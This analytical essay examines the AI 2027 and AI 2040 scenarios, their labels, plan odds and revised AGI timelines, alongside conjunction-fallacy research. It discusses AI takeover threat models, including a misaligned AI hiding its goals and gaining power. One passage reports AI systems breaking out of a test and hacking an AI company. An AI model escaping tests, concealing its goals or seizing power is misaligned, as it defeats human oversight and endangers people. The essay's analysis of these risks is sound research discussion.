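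In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a deal to slow AI down, and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause the training of new models. Research restarts in 2030, almost all of it in public view. By 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 people start handing control to AIs they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows.

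The AI Futures Project labels the story as a whole "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto also quotes a warning from the front page that the scenario "is not our best guess" about the future, the opposite of how the team described AI 2027. But the label fits some events in the 14-year story better than others. The authors recommend carrying out Plan A and predict its effects. They also had to forecast the years before the deal, and they made some choices just to keep the story moving.

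| Part of the story | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Events of 2027 and 2028 | Forecast | Those years turning out differently |
| The president choosing Plan A in 2029 | Recommendation | Reasons to think that it is a bad choice |
| China accepting the deal | Forecast of how China would respond | Reasons to think that China would refuse |
| Economic growth, jobs and alignment research in the 2030s | Forecast of what the plan would cause | Mistakes in the authors' models |
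| Superintelligence arriving soon after the handover in 2040 | Storytelling convenience | Very little |

The date for superintelligence without a deal is also a forecast. The AI Futures Project says that superintelligence would have arrived "in 2030, to be precise" if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted. In an August 2026 interview on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, Kokotajlo said that 2030 was Larsen's median. Kokotajlo's own median was probably 2028, so he considered this a slow scenario. He said the team was uncertain about timelines and wanted its scenarios to have different default years, and it had already used 2027. Even within the story, "to be precise" is a bit misleading, since Hamamoto reports that the branch without a slowdown reaches superintelligence in early 2031.

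*Plan A* assumes good decisions only from the United States. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, explained in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably, including trying to thwart America when they have reason to. So the authors had to explain why China would agree. They thought China would also worry about losing control of AI and about social disruption, and would welcome an enforced tie in a race it was losing.

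Advice to the American government can reasonably assume that the government follows it, but the advice is useless if it also needs China to be unusually generous. However, the authors did give America a lot of help. Genius-level AIs might be able to solve most of the country's problems by the mid-2030s, but politicians would still have to let them. The team's answer, which Alexander calls an "excuse", is that trustworthy AI forecasters advise voters and politicians so well that the political system starts to work better.

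Alexander says that the AIs start an intelligence explosion soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if they asked to wait until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them. He was speaking only for himself, but if he is right, the superintelligence in 2040 is neither a prediction nor a recommendation, and the title doesn't mean that it should arrive then.

### The odds the authors give Plan A

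One reader told Kokotajlo that his forecasting was excellent, but that he would surely find this "wishlist" too unlikely to be worth considering if he put a number on it. The authors had put numbers on it. AI 2040 also sketches other courses the United States could take, and Hamamoto reports the odds from a supplement that compares them:

| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
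|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to a slowdown that both can verify | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | The United States sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | The United States slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
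| D | Companies race at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The odds that each plan happens are shown as the range of estimates from five of the six authors. The last two columns show Lifland's medians, assuming that someone attempts the plan from early 2029. Another plan, Plan S ("shut it all down"), has no figures of its own in the comparison.

The first row gives Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 42% chance of producing a great future. Multiplying these gives the main story a probability of roughly 1% to 6%. Any particular version of that success, with its own years and treaty terms, is much less likely. AI 2040 is therefore far from a modal narrative at its level of detail. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely plan.

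Other published odds are slightly higher. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, give the authors' range as 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it", a broader category. On the Lawfare podcast, Frazier said Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered Plan D from 30% to 20% after OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Kokotajlo's starting figures fit the table if he is the author most optimistic about Plan A.

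Recommending Plan A can still be reasonable even if it isn't the most probable outcome, because an adviser, unlike a forecaster, also considers how much better an option is and whether anyone can make it more likely. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of a great future by 0.32 points and the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47. That could be worth a great deal of work even if Plan A never becomes likely. Alexander adds an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. If so, Plan A's current odds matter less than its odds once a crisis has started.

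The calculation depends on outcome estimates by Lifland, who is one of the people recommending the plan. He wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but confident that Plan A was substantially better than Plans B to D. The authors should be judged on that comparison. They don't claim that Plan A is safe. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and Rodriguez and Cox report that he compared this to "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

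No government will follow a 90-page story exactly, so it also matters what happens if the plan is followed badly. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, doesn't think Plan A is likely to happen, but he considers it reasonably robust to partial or poor implementation, since verification and transparency would provide much of the benefit by themselves. The team is more worried about Plan B, which governments could easily distort into sabotaging China without slowing down at home. Recommending an unlikely plan is much easier to justify when partial attempts at it would also be useful.

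### The less favoured plans

AI 2040 spends most of its length on a plan with a 15% chance at best and only sketches the plan its authors consider most likely. For Plan D, Hamamoto writes, the team describes events until roughly the start of the intelligence explosion and then refers readers to AI 2027's race ending. For Plan C, it refers them to the slowdown ending. AI 2027 therefore now also illustrates what happens if the United States rejects Plan A, although its dates are too early for that purpose.

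Kokotajlo calls the team's method "scenario scrutiny". The idea is that anyone with a plan should write a detailed story in which it succeeds, because many ambitious plans sound good in the abstract but turn out to be unworkable when someone thinks through the steps. The team did this thoroughly only for Plan A. Giving Plan A more space makes sense for a recommendation, but it makes the plans harder to compare. In a discussion of the announcement by the AI Futures Project, one author said that the shorter scenarios had less detail and "trailed off" without reaching a definite outcome.

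The difference in detail could bias the comparison in either direction. Writing out Plan A gave the authors more of a chance to find and fix its weaknesses than they had with Plan S, but it also gave critics far more to attack. A reader can't tell whether Plan S looks simpler because it is simpler or because nobody has written out its difficult parts.

The choice between Plans A and S is close. In the same discussion, the team says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect that a complete halt would collapse within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment by then. Soares has the opposite view. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes him as doubting that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks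 that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. So "recommendation" here means something like the best option the team has worked out in detail. Their subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of", is more accurate than calling it the best plan.

### Realism, hope and persuasion

Many readers couldn't tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before publication, called it an "optimistic forecast". He asked whether the handover to AI in 2040 was the best outcome the authors could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. The story looks the same in all three cases, because an optimistic forecast leaves out anything too implausible or too undesirable.

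In this case the authors seem to have compromised. Ngo wanted a much slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that the authors would prefer one too. The plan's happy ending is also hard to interpret. Bayesian Investor's review, *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), describes the narrative as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". In a copy on another site, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the reviewer observes that the tone suggests the handover will go well, but that the authors seem careful not to call it wise.

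The authors included other parts of the story because they thought nothing better was politically possible. Hamamoto describes a payment to every American adult, funded by permit fees on computing power and robots. It rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, while people outside the United States get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years. The authors don't think this is fair and call it "a concession to political reality". Without that note, a reader could reasonably conclude that they recommend giving Americans more than a hundred times as much as everyone else by 2035.

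Larsen has pointed critics to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts of the scenario from the realistic ones. This is a good idea, but most people who hear about the scenario won't open a supplement. AI 2027's footnote about the mode has the same weakness.

The team also shaped the story for its audience. It moved the question of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because, according to Alexander, it worried that policymakers in Washington would find it weird. An author who explained why Plan S leaves out human intelligence enhancement mainly cited doubts about its importance, but also mentioned that the subject would "raise a lot of hackles". Kokotajlo told Frazier that the team writes about a race with China because people in Washington already think that way, not because it likes the race. This isn't dishonest in a document that openly tries to persuade, but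 readers can't treat an omission as a sign that the team considers something unlikely or unimportant.

In AI 2027's fourth footnote, the authors denied aiming for a self-fulfilling prophecy. They do want to bring about the story in AI 2040. Kokotajlo made related recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, asking AI companies to be much more transparent and to spend less of their computing power on automating AI research.

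Ngo worries that the realistic parts of a recommendation can also be self-fulfilling. If even people who care about safety write as though the United States and China will race by default, trusting either country to be cautious starts to look naive. If they present a handover in 2040 as the slow option, anyone who wants a slower one looks extreme. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right about the race. Mowshowitz thought that people in Washington would have dismissed a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries. They may both be right, in which case the authors had to choose between being taken seriously now and encouraging an assumption they want to weaken.

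### Whether a disclaimer lets an author off

A critic could complain that labels like these are too convenient. A vivid story with dates, graphs and named laws can still make readers more worried or more hopeful when it carries such a label. The author looks prescient if events match the story, and can say it was never a prediction if they don't.

The launch of AI 2040 gives this complaint some support. Alexander introduced it as a wish list, not another prediction, but he also praised Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" and described the story as the best possible course of events "as predicted by the best AI forecasters alive". Mowshowitz also opened with the team's track record. Both labelled the story carefully, and skill at forecasting is relevant to predicting what a plan would do. But a good record at predicting AI capabilities is much weaker evidence of skill at predicting whether China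 would sign a treaty, or what would happen to the economy after most people stopped working.

The usual reply is that an illustration or recommendation still makes claims that can be disputed, though different ones from a forecast's. In response to AI 2040, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that there could be a realistic scenario with 50% economic growth in a year "that isn't really science fantasy". Calling the plan a recommendation doesn't answer this objection, because the growth figure is a prediction of what the plan would cause. The authors defend it with an economic model and admit that they are unsure of the numbers. Another critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, as the plan proposes.

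That strange proposal came from thinking through what could happen under the plan. The plan is meant to prevent a dangerous race, but it could cause a much faster one if the deal held for several years and then broke down. By then the world might have 100 times as much computing power for AI. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so 100 times as much would make it about ten times faster. A takeoff that would have taken a year without the deal would then take about five weeks.

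The team's answer was to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Either country could use their kill switches, and China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, so that each side's machines were within the other's reach. Someone can think this is a terrible idea and still agree that the problem is real. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the plan's weakest link is conduct, not technology. It also praises the team for this kind of openness, because most AI policy proposals are too abstract for anyone to test how they would fail.

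Criticism has also changed the authors' minds. In the story, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China make their deal. Kokotajlo told Frazier that this was possibly a mistake, because serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely. The team had reached this view within a month of publication, and on August 5 it published tentative proposals for such regulation.

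Kokotajlo's favourite comparison for scenario writing is military planning. As he tells it, Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway, and in one game the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north that destroyed the Japanese ships. The planners set this result aside because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know. The game was valuable because it exposed an assumption the whole plan relied on, and it would have been just as valuable if the planners had given an ambush only a 10% chance.

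The reply is right that a disclaimer doesn't put a story beyond criticism, but it is weaker for illustrations that claim only possibility. Almost anything that breaks no known law is possible, and showing that an event is very unlikely doesn't refute the claim that it could happen. Authors can fix this by specifying which steps their argument depends on. Lifland did something similar when he wrote that the high-level conclusions were essential to the recommendation but the specific estimates for each plan weren't.

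Forecasts that depend on a recommendation being followed may never be tested. The authors' forecasts for the 2030s assume that the United States adopts Plan A, and by their original odds there is an 85% to 97% chance that it won't. In that case nobody will find out whether the payments would have reached $1 million or whether the pause would have solved alignment. Critics therefore have to examine these forecasts through argument now, because there will probably be no outcomes to check them against later. The authors can still reasonably ask for a comparison with real alternatives, as they do in a postscript that warns against preferring a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

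The early chapters are easier to check, because they don't depend on the plan. In them, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and by 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. Kokotajlo says the team isn't confident about this part either, but these are ordinary forecasts and should be judged as such, even if the scenario as a whole is a recommendation. The authors gave the 2029 deal a chance of at most 15%, so it wouldn't count against them if it didn't happen, and if it did, they would deserve more credit for persuading people than for predicting it.

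## Whether detail makes a story seem more likely than it is

Readers form their own idea of how likely a dated narrative is, whatever label its author gives it. Critics worry that detail misleads readers, because each added detail makes a story less probable but can make it feel more probable. People may therefore overrate the most vivid forecasts. The drop in probability follows from logic, but whether readers' estimates rise has to be tested by experiment, which psychologists have been doing since the 1970s.

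### The conjunction rule and the people who break it

The conjunction rule says that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens. "China steals a leading AI model and AI takes over by 2035" therefore can't be more likely than "AI takes over by 2035". This is true even if a theft would make a takeover much more likely, because the shorter statement also covers every takeover without a theft.

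Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

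Expertise in the subject did little to prevent the mistake. They also asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is very unusual, both alone and paired with shortness of breath, which is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements.

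The experiment closest to dated narratives took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that both events would happen that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The more detailed forecast got more than three times the probability, although it can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

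The effect was smaller for a question about oil. Forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% drop in American oil consumption, while other forecasters gave 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices. Students similarly put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

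These averages show that at least one group was wrong, but not which. The analysts asked only about a suspension may have put its chance too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion, or those asked about an invasion and a suspension together may have put the chance too high because the invasion made the story convincing. The events of 1983 couldn't settle this, since one year without a suspension fits a 0.14% chance and a 0.47% chance about equally well.

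### Why a cause or a motive is persuasive

The added detail in the Polish example is a cause, and causes seem to be especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. They asked half of the students to rank several possible findings by likelihood, including that he had killed an employee and that he was a drug addict. Only 23% ranked the killing above drug addiction. For the other half, the researchers added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked the killing above drug addiction. The motive rules out every other reason he might have had, so it can only lower the probability, but it explains why such a man would kill someone.

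Dated narratives are full of causes and motives. In AI 2027, China steals a model because it is falling behind, and the theft makes the American company less willing to slow down. These links help readers work out what might lead to what, but they are also the kind of detail that made Mr P. seem more likely to be guilty.

Part of the explanation may be that people find it easier to judge an effect given its cause than to judge the two together. If an invasion had a 1% chance, and a suspension would follow 30% of the time, the chance of both would be only 0.3%. But people think of how relations would probably suffer badly if Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman thought that the higher chance of a suspension given an invasion raises people's estimates of the chance of both, without replacing them. To test the idea, they asked students about a health survey. Those who broke the rule estimated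 on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students, asked how many of the men over 55 had had one, gave an average of 59%. The two figures should have been about the same if the first group had simply been answering the easier question.

This matters for stories written one period at a time, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote theirs. Each event is supposed to be reasonable given what came before, and a reader may agree with every step. The reader can then feel that the whole story is reasonable without having multiplied the probabilities of the steps.

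Other psychologists found that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a study John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated his chances higher than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported a similar effect in 1982 for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested. Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and argued that temporarily treating a claim as true, by imagining or explaining it, is enough to make people more confident in it.

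If Koehler is right, authors are at greater risk than readers of overestimating a story's likelihood, because they may spend a year on something that takes an afternoon to read. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier by seven years while he was working on AI 2027. He has given reasons for the change, but there is no way to tell how much the writing itself contributed. That possible effect is a reason for forecasters to write down their probabilities before they start a story as well as after they finish.

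### Whether counting cases removes the error

A small change in wording can prevent many of these mistakes. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second figure as higher. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each category, only 25% made this mistake. The error rate fell to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55.

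This led to a long dispute. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that asking about frequencies can reduce or even eliminate many errors of judgment, and he and Ralph Hertwig found that the Linda effect disappeared when the same people estimated how many women were in each group. Kahneman and Tversky replied that it came back when different people estimated each group. Hertwig then suggested that some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". That would make the higher number correct. In his test, 30% of the people who saw this phrase asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

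Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, tried to settle the matter jointly, with Mellers as arbiter. Using several wordings, they asked some students how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and asked others how many were bank tellers and also feminists. Hertwig expected the phrase "and are" to remove the ambiguity and therefore the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to survive. Each man could run one further experiment after seeing the first results.

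Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the test with 1,032 people online. Here are the average answers from all four experiments:

| Experiment | Other categories on the page | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and" feminists | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
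| 2001, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, third | Five, which people ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The second experiment supported Hertwig, and the other two from 2001 supported Kahneman. Kahneman suspected that people reason more carefully about a category when they see it alone, and go by overall resemblance when they can compare it with another. But participants in the 2021 experiment saw one category at a time, and the effect still appeared with both wordings, so neither his suspicion nor the ambiguity of "and" seems to explain the whole pattern.

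An extra detail doesn't always make a description seem more likely, however. Both teams also described James, a rebellious dropout from a Bohemian family, and asked about Republicans and about Republicans who were artists. Mellers and colleagues found no effect for James in their first experiment, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found none either, with averages of 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republican artists. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life.

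For dated narratives, whether the same people estimate the likelihood of both the general and the detailed version probably matters more than the wording. Someone who sees "AI takes over" next to "China steals a model and AI takes over" has a good chance of noticing that one includes the other, but people who read a scenario see only the detailed version. An author could help by asking readers to imagine 100 ways the next decade might go and count how many have AI taking over, how many have China stealing a model first, and how many have the theft happening by February 2027.

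### The objection to AI stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this research to predictions about technology well before AI 2027. In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks about readers' favourite futurists, "How many details do they tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions?" He advises readers to require separate support for every detail. For example, if someone describes a future war that begins when China rejects an arms agreement, he asks how they know it will be China.

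He also points out that evidence for one part of a story isn't evidence for the whole story. In AI 2027, the team's forecast of computing power may be good evidence about how many chips a company will have in 2027, but it doesn't support the story's account of what a misaligned AI would want, even though both are written with the same confidence.

In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus calls AI 2027 "a house of improbable longshots" and says that a serious analysis would have put a probability on each one. His examples include making AI agents reliable, inventing neuralese, particular political choices, the motives of future machines, and humans losing without a fight. He supposes that the story needs eight such longshots and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. If they are independent, as he assumes for simplicity, the chance that all eight come true is 0.05⁸, or about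 4 in 100 billion. He concludes that the probability of the story's dark ending is "indistinguishable from zero."

Marcus doesn't list exactly eight steps or explain why each deserves 5%, so this is an illustration of how quickly probabilities shrink, and the answer depends almost entirely on the figure he chose:

| Chance of each step | Chance of all eight, if they are independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
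| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Marcus's better argument is that AI 2027 describes a series of ever more impressive AIs without explaining how anyone builds them, and hides the gap by switching to politics. For example, readers learn about one new model through a briefing for the president, not through an account of how it works. If he is right, most of the detail is in the parts that are easy to invent rather than the parts that matter most to the forecast. Marcus compares the result to the Linda problem, since people love concrete scenarios but aren't good at estimating probabilities from them.

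He also complains that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios and gives no odds for any. He corrects the first point in a footnote, since AI 2027 has two endings and he discusses only the darker one. The second point is fair, since the story gives no odds for either ending.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The most common reply is that nobody claims events will follow the exact path. Lifland agrees that most of the specific details in AI 2027 are unlikely. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post from outside the project with a similar title to Marcus's essay, also calls the scenario unlikely and one among many. But it describes the basic elements as "individually plausible" and concludes that something like the scenario could still happen eventually.

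Marcus's calculation depends on which outcome he is measuring. He estimates the chance that AI replaces everyone with domesticated, human-like creatures, a detail from the last page of the race ending. AI wiping out humanity would be just as bad without the creatures, and dropping that detail makes the outcome more probable by the conjunction rule he relies on. Several of his other longshots may also be unnecessary for a takeover. For instance, AI could take over without neuralese if some other technique made it just as capable.

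A simple example is a story with ten steps. Each step has an 80% chance of happening as written, independently of the others. If a step fails, there is a 50% chance that something else does the same job, so each job has a 90% chance of getting done.

| Result | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps happen as written | 0.8¹⁰ | 11% |
| The same ending, with at least one substitute | 0.9¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰ | 24% |
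| The same ending by either means | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| A different ending | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ | 65% |

The ending is more than three times as likely as the exact path. Even if the ending comes true, there is a 69% chance (24 out of 35) that at least one step in the story was wrong. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 story was right about useful AI assistants but wrong about training them on board games.

Substitutes do less to keep the ending on schedule. If each one takes an extra year to find, the histories that reach the ending do so 1.1 years late on average, and none does so early. This supports another of Marcus's points, that the whole timeline moves back if any longshot fails to arrive on time. He thinks the authors underestimate, by years or even decades, how long the world has to prepare. His claim that the scenario fails if any single step doesn't happen is much stronger, and it doesn't follow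 from a delay.

Some people think the delay hardly matters. *The AI 2027 Scenario* suggests adding 20 years to the story and asks whether that makes anyone feel much better, though it acknowledges that time matters because people need it to find solutions. Marcus writes that he can't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years, and that the world isn't prepared for it. He and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree much more about the date than about whether to worry.

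Marcus's answer is also too low because he assumes independence. In a hypothetical case, there is a 30% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of eight technical steps has a 90% chance of happening on time, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 34% chance overall, and multiplying these chances as though the steps were independent gives about 0.02%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the true chance of all eight happening on time is about 13% (0.3 × 0.9⁸ plus a negligible amount), which is more than 700 times higher.

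The correct method, which accounts for any connection between the steps, is to estimate the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply the results. Taking the earlier steps as given would make some later steps in AI 2027 much more likely. China, for example, is much more likely to risk stealing a model when that model is about to automate coding than in 2025. The political steps may gain less, because a company's progress on neuralese is weak evidence of how a committee of about ten people would vote.

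But however closely the steps are connected, the whole story can't be more probable than its least likely necessary step. If one necessary step had only a 5% chance, the story would have at most a 5% chance. Correlation can therefore raise the scenario's probability above 4 in 100 billion, but it can't make the scenario likely if Marcus is right about any of the individual steps. To defend a higher figure, the authors would have to argue that any such step is more likely than he thinks or that the story can reach its ending without it.

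### How multiplying can produce a figure that is too low

Yudkowsky warned about added details, but he also warned about the opposite mistake, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone breaks an outcome into many stages, gives each a modest probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is almost impossible. The arithmetic is correct, but small underestimates at each stage compound into a large one. For example, if ten stages each have a 90% chance and a sceptic gives each 80%, the sceptic's estimate for the outcome is 11% instead of 35%.

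The estimates might come out low for several reasons. People are reluctant to call a future event 98% likely, even when it is. They may judge a late stage as it looks today and forget that the earlier stages would have changed the world by then. And they can always add more stages. A nearly certain event may look doubtful after someone divides it into 20 parts and cautiously gives each one 90%, since 0.9²⁰ is about 12%.

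Overestimates compound just as fast, though. If the ten stages each have a 70% chance, an enthusiast who puts each at 80% gets 11% when the right answer is 3%. Multiplication is a fallacy only when the inputs are wrong, and calling an argument a "multiple-stage fallacy" doesn't show that they are. A critic of Marcus has to say which steps deserve more than 5%, and why.

Experiments give some reason to worry more about people who don't multiply probabilities at all. Tversky and Kahneman report that people in earlier studies generally estimated a higher probability for several things all happening than the product of their own estimates for each one. They thought that breaking events down and calculating gives some protection against such errors. They also warned that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable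 outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan going wrong.

Someone who reads AI 2027 as a story may give it too high a probability, while a critic who treats it as eight independent, unlikely steps gives it one that is far too low. A forecaster could guard against both errors by estimating the probability of the outcome directly, then again from the steps, allowing for other routes to the same outcome. If the answers are 30% and 0.1%, at least one is badly wrong, and comparing them helps locate the error.

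### Whether a story corrects neglect or creates bias

Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he meant this as an advantage. It could be one if people give too little weight to the possibility of an AI takeover because they can't picture it, since a story that makes it feel real would bring their estimates closer to the truth. But if their estimates were already reasonable, the same story would make them less accurate. Readers would say the story made the danger feel real in both cases, so their reactions can't show whether it improved their estimates.

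A story can be informative without being probable. Tversky and Kahneman saw that a useful forecast has to balance how informative it is against how likely it is to be right. A forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one between 3% and 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be correct. They also thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability.

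The analysts in Istanbul could have had a sound reason for their answers. Someone who had never considered a Russian invasion of Poland would learn of that possibility from the question, and might sensibly decide that a diplomatic break was more likely than they had thought. A month-by-month story about AI might be just as informative for people who have never thought about how an AI could gain power.

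One way to separate the two explanations is to mention a detail without asserting it. Tversky and Kahneman did this with Linda. They asked separate groups to rate different statements on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Linda is a bank teller | 3.3 |
| Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement | 3.9 |
| Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement | 4.5 |

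The first two statements mean the same thing, but mentioning feminism raised the rating by 0.6, and stating it as fact added another 0.6. The words "whether or not" gave people no information about bank tellers, so even the mention seems to have created bias. With AI, mentioning a possible path to takeover could be informative, because many people don't know how one might happen.

Researchers could run a similar test on AI scenarios. One group would estimate the chance of an AI takeover by 2035 without reading anything first. A second would first read a plain list of the ways it could happen, and a third would read a story containing the same mechanisms. If the list raised estimates as much as the story did, it would probably be because people had overlooked some of those mechanisms. If the story raised them much more, the difference would come from the storytelling.

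It would also help to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the human-like creatures at the end of AI 2027, which have no bearing on whether AI could take over. If people who read a version without the creatures thought a takeover less likely, vividness would be distorting readers' judgment. Another option is to give everyone two equally detailed stories, one about a takeover and one in which progress stalls, like CFG's Plateau, and vary which comes first. Readers who were only learning from the stories should reach about the same conclusion in either order. A big difference would mean that their estimates depended on which story was fresher in their minds.

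None of these tests would directly show whether readers had ended up closer to the truth. To find out, researchers would need questions whose answers will become known, such as whether AI systems will pass certain tests within a year or whether a government will introduce a particular rule. They could then compare forecasts from people who had read a scenario with forecasts from people who had read a plain summary of the same trends. Scenario readers should forecast better if the scenario corrected neglect, and should expect too many dramatic events too soon if it created bias. The results would be weaker evidence about a takeover, which is far less ordinary than anything researchers could ask about over a single year.

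The answer matters because overestimates can also do harm. Marcus mostly approves of the aims of AI 2027, since he thinks people are too passive about AI and governments have done too little. But he argues that stories about imminent AGI help companies such as OpenAI raise money, and that stories about a race with China strengthen people who want to go faster. If he is right, a scenario that makes readers overestimate the speed of AI progress could accelerate that progress, even if it also makes them more worried.

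A story could also correct a reader's neglect of one question while biasing them on another. AI 2027 gives reasons to think that a misaligned AI could hide its goals and gain power, and someone who had dismissed this as impossible might be right to change their mind. But the reasons to expect this in 2027 rather than 2035 are in the timelines forecast, and the plot adds almost none. Anyone who moves their expected date to 2027 because the story felt real is responding to its detail rather than to evidence about timing.

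## Revised dates, press reports and graded predictions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times since they published AI 2027. Their median dates for AGI moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Stated modal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2027 |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | |
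| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Early 2030s | 2028 (Kokotajlo) |

The medians up to January 2026 come from a history that the AI Futures Project published that month. In April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both medians moved about 1.5 years earlier, which gives the approximate dates in the table. The August figures for Kokotajlo come from a reader who quoted them in a comment on the project's update that month. Lifland agreed in another discussion that the gap between their medians had stayed about the same, so his median should be in the early 2030s. The project had published no newer timelines update by early October 2026.

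Kokotajlo's median is back within a few months of where it was at publication, but the exact month deserves little weight. The same reader asked why his median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for AGI, when the researcher should come first.

In one update, Kokotajlo's modal year for AGI moved later, from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, but his median moved earlier. This can happen if probability moves out of the 2030s and into 2028. A headline writer could have called the update a delay or an acceleration, depending on which number they picked.

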